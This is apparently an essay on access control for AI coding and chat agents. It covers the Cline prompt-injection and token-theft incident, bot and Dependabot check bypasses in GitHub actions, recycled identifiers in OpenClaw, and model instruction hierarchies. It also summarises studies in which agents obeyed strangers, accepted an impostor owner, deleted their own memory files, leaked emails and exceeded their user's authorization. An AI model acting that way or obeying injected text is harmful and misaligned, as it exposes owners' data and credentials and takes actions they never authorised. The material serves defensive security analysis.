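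On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used claude-code-action to sort and answer new issues. According to *Clinejection* (2026), by Khan, the security researcher who found the problem, the workflow set `allowed_non_write_users` to "*", which let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

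The maintainers had reduced the permissions of the agent's repository token, and the only other secret directly exposed to it was a key for Anthropic's service. But the agent's run shared a *cache*, which stores files for later jobs to reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who took over the agent could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing workflow to load, and that workflow held the publishing credentials. Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but this gave limited protection because the nightly credentials could publish production versions too.

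Khan tested the first part of this route in a copy of the repository, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the injected instructions in every attempt. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry that developers install software from, and left the exposed one working.

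On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. It was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. The security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that it considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start its gateway. Someone with the same access could have published something much more harmful.

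It isn't certain that the thief got the token through the issue workflow. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the release cache between 31 January and 3 February, and called the workflow the most obvious route. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the culprit as unknown. It is clear, though, that for about seven weeks the wildcard let any GitHub user start an agent that could run shell commands and was connected to Cline's releases through the cache.

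As permanent repairs, Khan advised Cline to limit the agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, to keep caches out of workflows that hold publishing credentials, and to publish nightly versions under a separate identity. None of Khan's recommended permanent repairs involved removing the wildcard. Keeping it makes sense for an issue sorter, since most of the people who need the sorter have no write access. With those repairs, a stranger could still have started the agent but would have had much less to gain.

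Permissions that look harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Anthropic's advice allows strangers to start a workflow that labels issues, and that workflow needs permission to edit them. RyotaK showed, as Vazquez-Elsayed explains, that a stranger who took over the labelling agent could use this permission to alter an issue written by a trusted person. If that person had just started a more powerful agent on the issue, the second agent might read the altered text. Its trigger gate would have worked correctly, because a trusted person did start it.

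Anthropic has since added protections against such edits and stopped publishing summaries of the agent's work by default, because the summaries could reveal secrets. When a workflow admits people without write access, the action now tries to hide credentials from the programs that Claude starts. Anthropic says this "reduces but does not eliminate" the risk.

### Services that have to be public

Some agents exist to serve strangers, and a rule that refuses unknown people would defeat their purpose.

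This is a good reason to use "*", but it doesn't make "*" a control. Whoever runs the service has chosen not to restrict who may start the agent. AWS treats public buckets the same way. It recommends blocking all public access, but allows owners to relax the block for something like a public website. Its review tool also lets owners record that a bucket is meant to be public and archive the warning. This doesn't make the bucket any less public. It only lets the next reviewer see that somebody knew the bucket was public.

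A public agent passes the test only if *T* is empty, so every action it can take must be one the owner would let any stranger cause, including spending the owner's money. AWS warns that if everyone can write to a bucket, anyone can store files there at the owner's expense. An agent that only answers questions has the same problem, because each answer costs the owner money.

### Harder cases

When OpenClaw's group policy is `open` in a family chat, it admits everyone who can post there. It passes the test if the owner trusts the whole family with everything the agent can do. The protection comes entirely from whoever controls invitations to the chat. If a relative adds a new partner or a builder, *T* may gain a member while the configuration stays the same. An owner who uses `open` therefore has to treat each invitation as a grant of access to the agent.

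A rule that admits any member of a company's Slack workspace is a real control against outsiders, because the workspace excludes most of the world. The control depends on the company closing accounts when people leave. Against colleagues it may do nothing, because most people who can post in an ordinary channel are already members. That is fine for an agent that books meeting rooms, but for one that can read salaries, *T* includes most of the company.

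The protection from a rule that admits any signed-in account depends on what a person needs to do to get an account. Requiring a free account that takes a minute to create is little better than admitting "*", as the GKE case shows. Requiring a bank account gives more protection because the bank has checked the customer's identity and can trace them. Even so, a bank's customers belong to *T* with respect to each other's money, so a login alone can't authorise an agent to show someone a balance.

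A maintainer might set `allowed_bots` to "*", which admits any bot, because a few useful bots work on the project. Anthropic's documentation warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's permissions on the repository, and that on a public project the bot could belong to anyone who has created a GitHub App. A stranger without write access can therefore get around the write-access check by sending a request through a bot. Anthropic also proposed putting a warning in the setting's description, where a maintainer is more likely to see it. A list of named bots is much safer, provided the check on the names is sound.

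Some workflows start only if a comment contains a phrase such as "/claude". Like OpenClaw's mention requirement, this rejects messages that lack the phrase but doesn't restrict who can use it. Keeping the phrase secret wouldn't help for long on a public project, because anyone can read the workflow file and earlier comments. OpenWrt, a project that makes software for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that combines a required phrase with the author-association check that Wiz suggests. Only the check keeps strangers out. A note in the file describes the permitted authors as users with write access, but the check doesn't guarantee that they have it.

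### Comparing classes of users

Three factors help an owner compare rules. The size of the class a rule admits affects how likely it is to already contain someone hostile. The effort or money needed to join, either by registering or by taking over a member's account, determines whether a hostile outsider would try. The authority that members can reach determines what a hostile member would gain.

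The table applies these to an imaginary software company. All the numbers are invented, including the assumption that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone who would misuse the agent. The publishing key is realistic, because Microsoft lists package publishing tokens among the secrets that a GitHub runner may hold.

| Who may start the agent | Accounts admitted | Hostile accounts expected | Cost for an outsider to join | Authority reached, and its value to an attacker |
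|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | $0 | Publishing key, $50,000 |
| Any GitHub user | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | $0 | Labels on issues, $0 |
| Any GitHub bot | 1,000,000 | 100 | $20 | Publishing key, $50,000 |
| Any website account | 200,000 | 20 | $1 | All customers' orders, $5,000 |
| Any workspace member | 300 | 0.03 | $3,000 | Sales database, $20,000 |
| Any workspace member | 300 | 0.03 | $3,000 | Meeting-room calendar, $50 |
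| Five listed maintainers | 5 | 0.0005 | $60,000 | Publishing key, $50,000 |

Rules that admit any GitHub user, bot or website account fail wherever the agent can reach something valuable, both because these groups already contain hostile accounts and because outsiders can easily join them. Admitting any GitHub user is acceptable for the agent that only labels issues, since an attacker gains nothing by starting it.

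The workspace has only about a 3% chance of containing a hostile member, but admitting everyone in it is still risky because an outsider could spend $3,000 on stealing an employee's login and gain a sales database worth $20,000. The same rule is adequate for the calendar. If the company wants every employee to use the agent, disconnecting it from the sales database would help more than any change to the admission rule.

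The list of five maintainers passes only because breaking into one of their accounts costs more than the key is worth. If the company's product became popular and the key's value rose to $100,000, the list would no longer be enough. The company would need to protect those accounts better or use an agent that doesn't have the key.

Real owners won't have figures like these, and it is plainly unrealistic to assume that strangers and employees are equally likely to be hostile. But rough orders of magnitude are often enough. If joining is free and the agent holds a publishing key, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

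### What has to protect a public agent

Once an owner admits everyone, protection has to come from controls that apply after the agent starts. The agent's credentials come first, because a stranger who takes over a run can use any credential the run can reach. Anthropic advises projects that admit people without write access to use the temporary token that GitHub creates for each job, with as few permissions as possible. A personal token stays the same between runs, so strangers could recover it a little at a time. Limiting the agent's tools also helps, but Anthropic says this may only slow the recovery of a token.

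The owner also needs to trace what the run shares with more privileged runs. In Cline's case this was a cache, and in RyotaK's it was the text of an issue. A list of the agent's permissions would not show that either could lead to a publishing credential or a more powerful agent. The owner can check for such links by assuming that a stranger controls everything the run can write, then finding which other jobs read any of it.

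Some actions, such as issuing a refund, can't be made safe for everyone, so the program has to check each attempt against the requester's own permissions. The owner also needs a cap on spending and on the number of actions. Claude-code-action, for instance, can limit how many times a run may call a given script, so an agent that labels issues might get two calls per issue. A stranger could still waste those two calls, but couldn't relabel the whole project in one run.

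## Checking that the sender is the one the rule means

A list of five maintainers keeps strangers out only if the program can tell when a message comes from one of the five. The program can't observe the sender directly, so it compares the list with an *identifier* supplied by GitHub or a messaging app, such as a username, phone number or account number. In terms of the earlier test, the owner means to admit a set of people *A*, but the program admits *A*′, everyone who can send a message with a matching identifier. The rule protects an action only if *A*′ contains nobody from *T*.

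Researchers have found many flaws in OpenClaw, claude-code-action and codex-action that made *A*′ larger than *A*. These flaws were in the ordinary code around the model, so a better model would not have fixed them.

### Any account ending in "[bot]"

A *GitHub App* is a program that acts on GitHub under its own account, and GitHub gives that account a name ending in "[bot]". People can't put brackets in their usernames, so the ending reliably shows that an account belongs to an app, but not who controls the app.

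claude-code-action and codex-action check a person by asking GitHub what permission that person has on the repository. Wiz found that both could skip this lookup for any account whose name ended in "[bot]". In codex-action this happened only if the project had turned on a setting called `allow-bots`. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* accurately described the setting as letting apps and bots bypass the write-access check, but a maintainer could easily have assumed that it covered only apps the project had installed.

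The shortcut assumes that a repository's administrators choose which apps to install. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the shortcut fails on public repositories because an app can open an issue or a pull request there without being installed. A stranger could therefore register an app, use it to write to the project, and pass the check.

Programmers have a practical reason to treat bots separately, because GitHub's permission lookup is for people and returns a "not found" error for an app. Copilot's *Fix assertTrustedCheckoutRuntime for bot/app actors (Copilot, dependabot)* (2026) describes how this error stopped GitHub Agentic Workflows from handling pull requests written by Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. The fix also exempts bots from the lookup, but only after the program has confirmed that the pull request doesn't come from a fork. This exemption is much narrower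 because a stranger can't create a branch in the project's own repository.

Wiz wrote that a project had to loosen its bot settings before an outsider's app could get in. RyotaK found that claude-code-action could let one in with its default settings. The action has a *tag mode*, in which the agent answers someone who mentions it, and an *agent mode*, in which it runs a prompt the project wrote in advance. Only tag mode had a second check, which queried GitHub to see whether the sender's account belonged to a human user.

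Anthropic used agent mode in its own repositories, including the one that holds the action's code. Someone who took over that agent could have changed the action for every project that uses it. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use the action. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories, and The Hacker News reported no public sign that anyone had used it against a real target. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity.

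RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026. Three days later, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (ashwin-ant, 2026) added the missing check, so agent mode now refuses bots unless the project has listed them. The description of the change says the agent had been starting itself repeatedly, so quickly that some users got banned, and doesn't mention strangers.

The repair also broke a workflow that tests changes to the Linux kernel. A bot that nobody had listed in the settings had been starting the workflow's AI code review. A maintainer wrote that the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug", and fixed the workflow by naming the permitted bots. This illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default, because the omission had gone unnoticed under the old check but came to light within four days under the new one.

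The new default doesn't help a project that lists bots, because the action accepts any bot with a listed name and, as Anthropic warns, doesn't check its permissions. Wiz points out that if a project lists an app name that nobody has registered, perhaps because a maintainer misspelt it, a stranger can register an app under that name and pass the check. Wiz calls these names "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with web domains that lapse while other sites still rely on them.

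OpenAI made a larger change when it introduced codex-action's current bot settings, which make projects name each outside bot. The action no longer trusts every name ending in "[bot]", but a listed bot still skips the permission lookup. A stronger check would confirm that the project has installed the app and given it write access, as the lookup already confirms write access for people. It would also stay current, because a person who had lost write access or an app that had been uninstalled would fail the next lookup. With a list of names, they would still be admitted until somebody edited it.

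### Names that change hands

Bot names are one example of a wider problem. Some identifiers can change, and a different person may hold them next year. Others are *immutable*, meaning the platform assigns them once and never gives them to anyone else.

Each Telegram account has a permanent number and an @username that can change. According to OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist accepted usernames until version 2026.2.14. If a permitted colleague gave up a username and a stranger took it, the stranger inherited the colleague's access, even though the owner had not changed the allowlist. The US government's record of the same flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-28480*, calls these recycled usernames.

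The repaired version accepts only numeric IDs. OpenClaw's audit command warns about old entries that aren't numeric, and its repair command tries to convert them. The conversion can find only the account that holds the username now, so if the name has changed hands, it puts a stranger's permanent ID on the list. Owners should confirm each converted entry with the person they meant to admit.

Other OpenClaw channels had the same weakness:

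- For Google Chat, owners could list people by email address as well as by permanent account ID, according to GitLab. Companies sometimes give a departed employee's address to somebody new.
- For Zalo, a messaging app popular in Vietnam, Vulners' *GHSA-F5MF-3R52-R83W* describes a check that matched groups by name instead of by their stable IDs. Where the owner had also set loose rules for senders, a different group could match the entry.

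A display name is weaker still, since many apps let people set it to whatever they like. A model that recognises its owner by display name has no protection against someone who copies that name.

People can't tell from an immutable identifier whom it belongs to, so an owner looking through a list of ten-digit numbers won't notice that one is wrong. It is sensible to keep each person's name next to their number, provided the program ignores the name.

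Checking an account number also only works if the message carrying it is authentic. In an optional mode, Telegram delivers messages to OpenClaw by calling a web address on the owner's system, and a shared secret shows that the call comes from Telegram. GitLab reports that if the owner hadn't set the secret, the gateway could accept calls from anyone who could reach the address. A stranger could then send a forged message with a permitted person's account number, and the allowlist would accept it because the number matched, even though nothing had authenticated the sender.

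### Helpers that act for someone else

Dependabot is GitHub's bot that proposes updates to outdated components. Because its updates are routine, many projects let it start workflows that outsiders can't, and some merge its proposals automatically. These workflows usually identify Dependabot by the *actor*, the account GitHub names as responsible for the run.

Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* explains that the actor on a pull request is the last account that did something to it, which need not be the account that wrote the change. People can give Dependabot instructions in a comment, so an outsider can make Dependabot the last account to act on a pull request whose content the outsider controls. GitHub then reports the actor correctly, and the name matches the one on the list, but the content comes from a stranger. This makes Dependabot a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

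The problem is older than AI actions. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-19473 · Github · Github-Action-Merge-Dependabot* (2022) describes a tool that approved and merged Dependabot's proposals after checking only the actor's name, not the cryptographic signature that shows whether Dependabot made the change. Boost Security's *Weaponizing Dependabot* reports that someone used the actor trick in a December 2024 attack on Kong Ingress Controller, software that routes web traffic into Kubernetes clusters. Boost Security was still finding the same weakness in many important open-source projects.

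Wiz found that several popular projects had let Dependabot start claude-code-action, and considered this more common than the looser bot settings. In its test, the action refused a run when an outsider was the actor, then allowed one after the outsider prompted Dependabot to act. After Wiz's report, OpenAI removed Dependabot from the accounts that codex-action trusts. Anthropic clarified its documentation, but a project can still put Dependabot on its list of allowed bots. A review comment on the January fix suggested Dependabot as the example of a bot to allow.

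A project that wants an agent to review Dependabot's updates should check more than the actor. It can require that Dependabot opened the pull request, that the branch is in the project's own repository and that Dependabot signed the changes. These checks establish where the code came from, but they don't cover comments that other people add to the same pull request, which the agent may also read.

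OpenClaw had a similar flaw inside its own gateway, which gives each connected device a token listing what the device may do. A device could have permission to send messages but not to approve commands awaiting the owner's consent. If the device tried to approve a command directly, the gateway checked the token and refused. But GitLab describes how the device could send the approval as a chat command instead. The code that handled chat commands passed the request on through an internal client with full privileges, and the final step checked that client's permissions instead of the device's, so the approval went through. Code that acts for someone else has to pass on that person's permissions, and the code that carries out the action has to check them.

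### Empty lists

An empty list of permitted senders could mean that nobody may write or that anyone may. Programs that choose the second meaning accept messages from everyone if the owner forgets to fill in the list.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) records such a flaw in OpenClaw's optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. Before version 2026.2.22, an empty list of permitted senders left the `pairing` and `allowlist` policies with no effect, so strangers could send the assistant direct messages. An owner who chooses `pairing` in order to approve people as they write has little reason to fill in the list beforehand, so the vulnerable configuration would have looked like an ordinary new installation. OSV rates the flaw 6.3 out of 10.

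It is easy to write this kind of mistake. A programmer may want the check to stay out of the way until the owner has made a list, and so write a rule that refuses a sender *s* if

*L* ≠ ∅ and *s* ∉ *L*

where *L* is the list. When *L* is empty, the first half is false and the rule never refuses anyone. The safe version drops the first half and refuses whenever *s* ∉ *L*. An owner who really wants to admit everyone then has to write "*", which at least leaves a visible sign in the configuration.

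The owner of an OpenClaw bot could fill in the list of allowed user IDs in its plugin for Twitch, a live-streaming site, and still be exposed. The documentation described this list as a strict allowlist, but according to GitLab, the plugin admitted any Twitch user who could mention the bot if the owner had left a second setting, for permitted roles, empty. To notice this, the owner would have had to know how the program combined the two settings.

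Missing keys can have the same effect as missing names. If the owner hadn't entered the key for checking signatures, OpenClaw's voice-call plugin could accept unsigned notifications that appeared to come from the telephone company Telnyx. A plugin that can't check a signature should refuse the notification and tell the owner which setting is missing.

If a GitHub permission lookup fails, claude-code-action can't determine whether to admit the sender. A reviewer of the action's January repair suggested a test to confirm that it refuses to run in this situation. Refusing means that a GitHub outage stops the agent for everybody, but for an agent that can change code, this is usually much better than letting strangers in.

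### Approval that spreads from one place to another

When an OpenClaw owner pairs someone, the approval is supposed to cover direct messages only. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes a flaw in the BlueBubbles plugin that also let paired people through the sender check for group chats when the owner had set groups to `allowlist` and had not listed them. This happened because the group check fell back to the store of paired senders. OpenClaw's separate iMessage channel had the same flaw.

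OpenClaw fixed the BlueBubbles plugin in version 2026.2.26. It considers the flaw a limited inconsistency because the flaw didn't let anyone cross a trust boundary or gain control of the machine, and GitLab rates it 4.3 out of 10. Those assessments are fair for most owners, because a paired person can already ask the agent for nearly anything in a direct message. The flaw is more serious if the owner has given the group's agent different tools, or if the group's conversation contains things the paired person shouldn't see.

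A related flaw in OpenClaw's Slack channel was more serious. If the owner had opened direct messages to everyone, anyone who could message the bot could also run privileged slash commands. OpenClaw used the owner's setting for who could chat to decide who could give commands. Other programs make this mistake because sharing one list is easier for the programmer and saves the owner from entering the same names twice.

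A safer design stores each approval with its *scope*, the place and kind of action it covers. The gateway would record that a colleague may send direct messages on WhatsApp, and a check for a group or a command would look only for an approval that covers that group or command. The owner would sometimes have to approve the same colleague twice, but the program could make this less tedious by offering to copy an approval to a new place if the owner confirms.

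### Approval of one event, text from another

An approval can also end up covering text added later. When a maintainer starts claude-code-action by labelling an issue, the action checks that the maintainer has write access. It also leaves out comments posted after the label, so that nobody can add new text to a run the maintainer has already approved.

In August 2026, the security company CodeAnt AI reported a flaw in the way these two protections worked together. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the action took the maintainer's identity from GitHub's original notice of the event, but looked up the time separately by searching the issue's history for the newest event with the same label, whoever had caused it. GitHub's *triage* role lets a collaborator manage labels and issues but not change code. Someone with that role couldn't start the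 agent, but could move the cut-off forward and get a later comment into the maintainer's run.

Jha tested this with simulated accounts and a local repository. The maintainer's task was to copy a value from the issue's discussion into a file. The late comment contained only a false value, with no instructions to the model. The agent wrote the false value into the file, saved the change and uploaded it. In the comparison runs, where the cut-off stayed in place, the comment never reached the model and the agent created no file. Each result was the same in all three runs. A model that had learned to refuse injected instructions would have had none to refuse, because it was doing what the maintainer asked.

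The cause resembles that of the Telegram flaw, where two people could hold the same username at different times. The action needed the particular event that the maintainer caused, but it accepted any event with the same type and label. Jha recommends using an identifier or time from the original notice. If the action has to search the history, it should require that the same person caused the event, and refuse to run if more than one event could match.

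Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated it 7.5 out of 10. As of 24 August 2026, Jha knew of no confirmed repair. Only existing collaborators can exploit the flaw, and only in projects that use a label to start the agent. But large open-source projects often give the triage role to volunteers they barely know. These projects can protect themselves by letting only people with write access apply the trigger label, or by starting the agent another way.

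## Letting the model decide whose instructions count

After a program has identified a sender, something still has to decide what that sender may ask for. Many owners leave this to the model, naming themselves in its standing instructions and trusting it to refuse everyone else. This works only if the model has learned to give some sources of text more weight than others.

### Ranked sources of instruction

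A program that uses a language model normally sends it a list of messages, each with a *role* that shows where the text came from. The program sets the role, so a stranger can't raise a message's rank by writing that they are the developer.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets out an order of authority:

1. OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override
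2. System messages, which only OpenAI can supply
3. Developer messages, from whoever built the application
4. User messages
5. OpenAI's default guidelines, which a user can override just by implying a different preference
6. Text with no authority, including tool results, quoted passages and the model's own earlier messages

When instructions conflict, the model should ignore any that contradicts a higher level, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that looks like a mistake. Text with no authority counts only if someone higher up has delegated authority to it, as when a user asks the agent to follow the steps on a company web page. Even then, OpenAI wants the model to use judgement. In one of its examples, an attacker has edited such a page to tell the agent to turn off two-factor authentication, and the model should stop and ask the user. OpenAI revised the document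 in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* don't list any change to the ranking.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, has a similar order but applies it less strictly. Anthropic comes first, then *operators*, the businesses and individuals that build on its models, and then users. Anthropic calls these three Claude's principals, a narrower use of the term than is usual in security, because it covers only those whose instructions the model should act on. Claude should be considerate to other people in a conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation, but needn't obey them. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands, and doubt any unverified claim that a message comes from Anthropic.

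Neither ranking has a separate level for an agent's owner among the people who chat with it. If the program gives everyone in a group chat the user role, the owner and a stranger have the same rank. Read literally, OpenAI's rule about later messages would then let the stranger override the owner's earlier request. The owner can try to prevent this by using the standing instructions, which rank higher, to name the people whose requests count. The model then has to work out who is speaking, and Anthropic leaves unclear roles to Claude's judgment.

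A program can also give text too high a rank, as Cline's workflow did when it put strangers' issue titles in the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions.

### How a model learns the ranking

Companies train models to give responses that follow the ranking. At Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution to critique and revise its own answers during training.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't yet fully behave as intended. Training can't cover every situation that arises in real use, and it can lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

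The ranking is therefore a learned tendency. The model will usually refuse an instruction from the wrong source, but its answer can change with the wording and with whatever else is in its context. A program that compares two account numbers, by contrast, will refuse a mismatch every time, however the sender words the message.

### Why owners might prefer a model's judgement

People ask agents to do too many kinds of things for an owner to write a rule for each. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to look through an inbox and suggest which messages to delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but also deletes several emails. The next day, the same user might reasonably ask it to delete everything it had suggested. The agent needs the same access to the mailbox for both requests, and only the user's wording shows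 that deletion is allowed on the second day. A fixed permission would allow deletion on both days or on neither, unless the user remembered to change the setting.

A model can also consider why someone wants something. In OpenAI's example of the altered web page, the user authorised the agent to follow the page, so a rule that checked only for the user's approval would let the harmful step through. But a model may notice that an IT department is unlikely to want its staff to weaken their own accounts.

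Anthropic argues more generally that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. It would rather trust a capable model's judgment, as one would an experienced professional's. It also worries that narrow rules may have broad effects on a model's character. For instance, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

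But Anthropic accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. At least the first and last of these conditions apply to an agent that holds a publishing key and accepts messages from strangers, so by Anthropic's own reasoning a fixed rule is the better choice there.

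### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents decide whose instructions to follow when they deal with real people. The six OpenClaw agents had email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service, and each had an owner and its own virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All could run any shell command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

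The second case study tested whether agents would obey people who didn't own them. These people asked the agents to list, create and transfer files, run commands and hand over emails. The agents carried out most of these requests, even ones that had no clear reason and did nothing for the owner. A researcher told Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails in a particular format. Ash returned 124 email records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

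The agents did refuse some requests. Doug, one of the Claude agents, became suspicious when a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, and declined, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the same exchange. Another time, a researcher asked Doug and Mira, the other Claude agent, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later discussed this, Doug pointed out that the researcher had begun with a friendly conversation about research and then worked up to requests about the file system, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

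This exchange gives some evidence for both sides. Doug recognised a pattern across several harmless-looking requests, which a simple file permission could not do. But two agents running on the same model gave opposite answers to the same request, and Mira moved the file before they discussed it.

In the eighth case study, a researcher tested whether an agent, Ash, would recognise an impostor. Ash had already refused the researcher's requests for sensitive information and told the researcher to ask its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed, and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted them as Chris. It began to carry out a request to shut down the system, deleted the files that held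 its memory and tool settings, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

Ash had caught the impostor the first time because it could compare the new name with the earlier messages. The new channel had no such history. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions along with the name. This would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison and act on it. Ordinary code that compared the account's ID with the owner's would have refused the researcher in both channels.

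In a later case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they confirmed their conclusion by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said had been stolen, so a real thief would have given them the same reassurance.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, as security testers do, rather than trying to estimate how often agents fail. One example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The results show that agents with this set-up could obey strangers and accept a false owner, but not that most agents would, or that Claude is safer than Kimi. The set-up was also unusually permissive, with no restrictions on tools, and newer models have since replaced both models tested.

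Shapira and colleagues nevertheless think part of the problem is fundamental. Like David C, they argue that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, although roles help if a model has learned to respect them. They add that a model can't verify a statement in its prompt about who owns it. This explains well what happened in the private channel, where Ash had only a name to go on, and anyone could type that name.

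### Measuring how often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues study a related question with their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, which measures whether an agent stays within what its own user asked for when no access control forces it to.

Researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that the instruction didn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment leaves the forbidden action possible, so the result depends on the agent's choice. The agent can also ask a simulated user for guidance at any point.

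Zhang and colleagues ran each of 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the programs that connect a model to its tools). This gave 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether the agent had taken a forbidden action. It agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, reasoning effort and harness. Agents that completed the task broke the rules about as often, in 1,209 of 6,327 runs. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

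Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This goes too far as a claim about everyday use, because they built the tasks from situations where agents had already gone wrong. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed any others.

Part of the benchmark measures how well current models follow the ranking of instructions. In each of 87 pairs of similar tasks, one version contained hostile text that ordered the forbidden action or misrepresented what the user had allowed, while the other contained ordinary pressure with no malicious intent. The table shows how often each model took a forbidden action.

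| Model | With hostile text | With ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The hostile text came from sources such as files, stored memory and other people's messages, not from the user. Under OpenAI's ranking it would have no authority, and Anthropic would have Claude treat it as information. A model that followed either ranking should therefore almost never have acted on it. The 17.6% figure may overstate how often models broke the ranking, because an agent might have overstepped in some of those runs anyway. It also doesn't measure how often an agent would obey a stranger who messages it directly. Still, it is close to the 19% average that Mellafe Zuvic found for flagship models in a different test.

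More surprisingly, models that have learned to be suspicious of hostile text seem to be less careful when nothing looks hostile (second column). OpenAI says its tests show broad improvement in how well its models follow the Model Spec, and this may well include how they rank instructions. But better resistance to attackers would not necessarily fix the ordinary cases.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking plausibly helped, because the simulated user refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. But the difference doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, since agents may be more likely to ask in tasks where the limit is easier to see.

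### Training a model to check permissions first

The agents in both studies had to infer from ordinary language what people were allowed to do. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave models explicit permission labels and trained them to check the labels before answering.

In their system, the program puts the user's labels into the system prompt, where the user can't edit them. Each tool and document also has labels. Before it answers, the model has to write down which labels the request requires, which labels the user has, and whether they match. It should go ahead only if

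required labels ⊆ user's labels

that is, only if the user has every label the request needs. The training data covered users with all the necessary labels, users with the wrong ones and users with none. In the last two cases the model learned to refuse.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three small models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks included answering questions from documents and choosing actions on a phone. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. On the phone tasks, accuracy for authorised users was between 94.5% and 96.1%, within a percentage point of ordinary training. Accuracy fell more on a broad test of academic knowledge, where one model dropped from 67.3% to 57.0%.

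The researchers also tried to persuade the models to give restricted answers, with techniques such as false expert endorsements and logical appeals. For users with the wrong labels, the attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. An earlier method that also relied on labels in the prompt failed in most of the same tests, often more than 90% of the time. The new method was weaker for users with no labels. The smallest model gave them restricted answers in 6.5% of cases even without an attack, and in 9.1% under the most successful attack.

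These results are impressive for such small models, but the researchers gave the models an easier problem than Ash had. The program had already established who the user was and what labels they held, so the models largely had to compare two lists, which ordinary code can do without error. If a document has a label, a program can withhold it before the model sees it, so the model can't reveal it.

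The model is more useful for the first step, working out which labels a freely worded question requires. It especially helps when the answer is in the model's own parameters, because there is no file to withhold. In one test, the labels covered knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted false statements into the model's written check, such as a claim that an authorised user lacked permission. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, which they take as evidence that the written check determines the answer. But an attacker might also be able to make the model comply by inserting a false claim that an unauthorised user has permission, so the method's security depends on keeping outsiders' text out of the check.

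### Whether a model can be the final check

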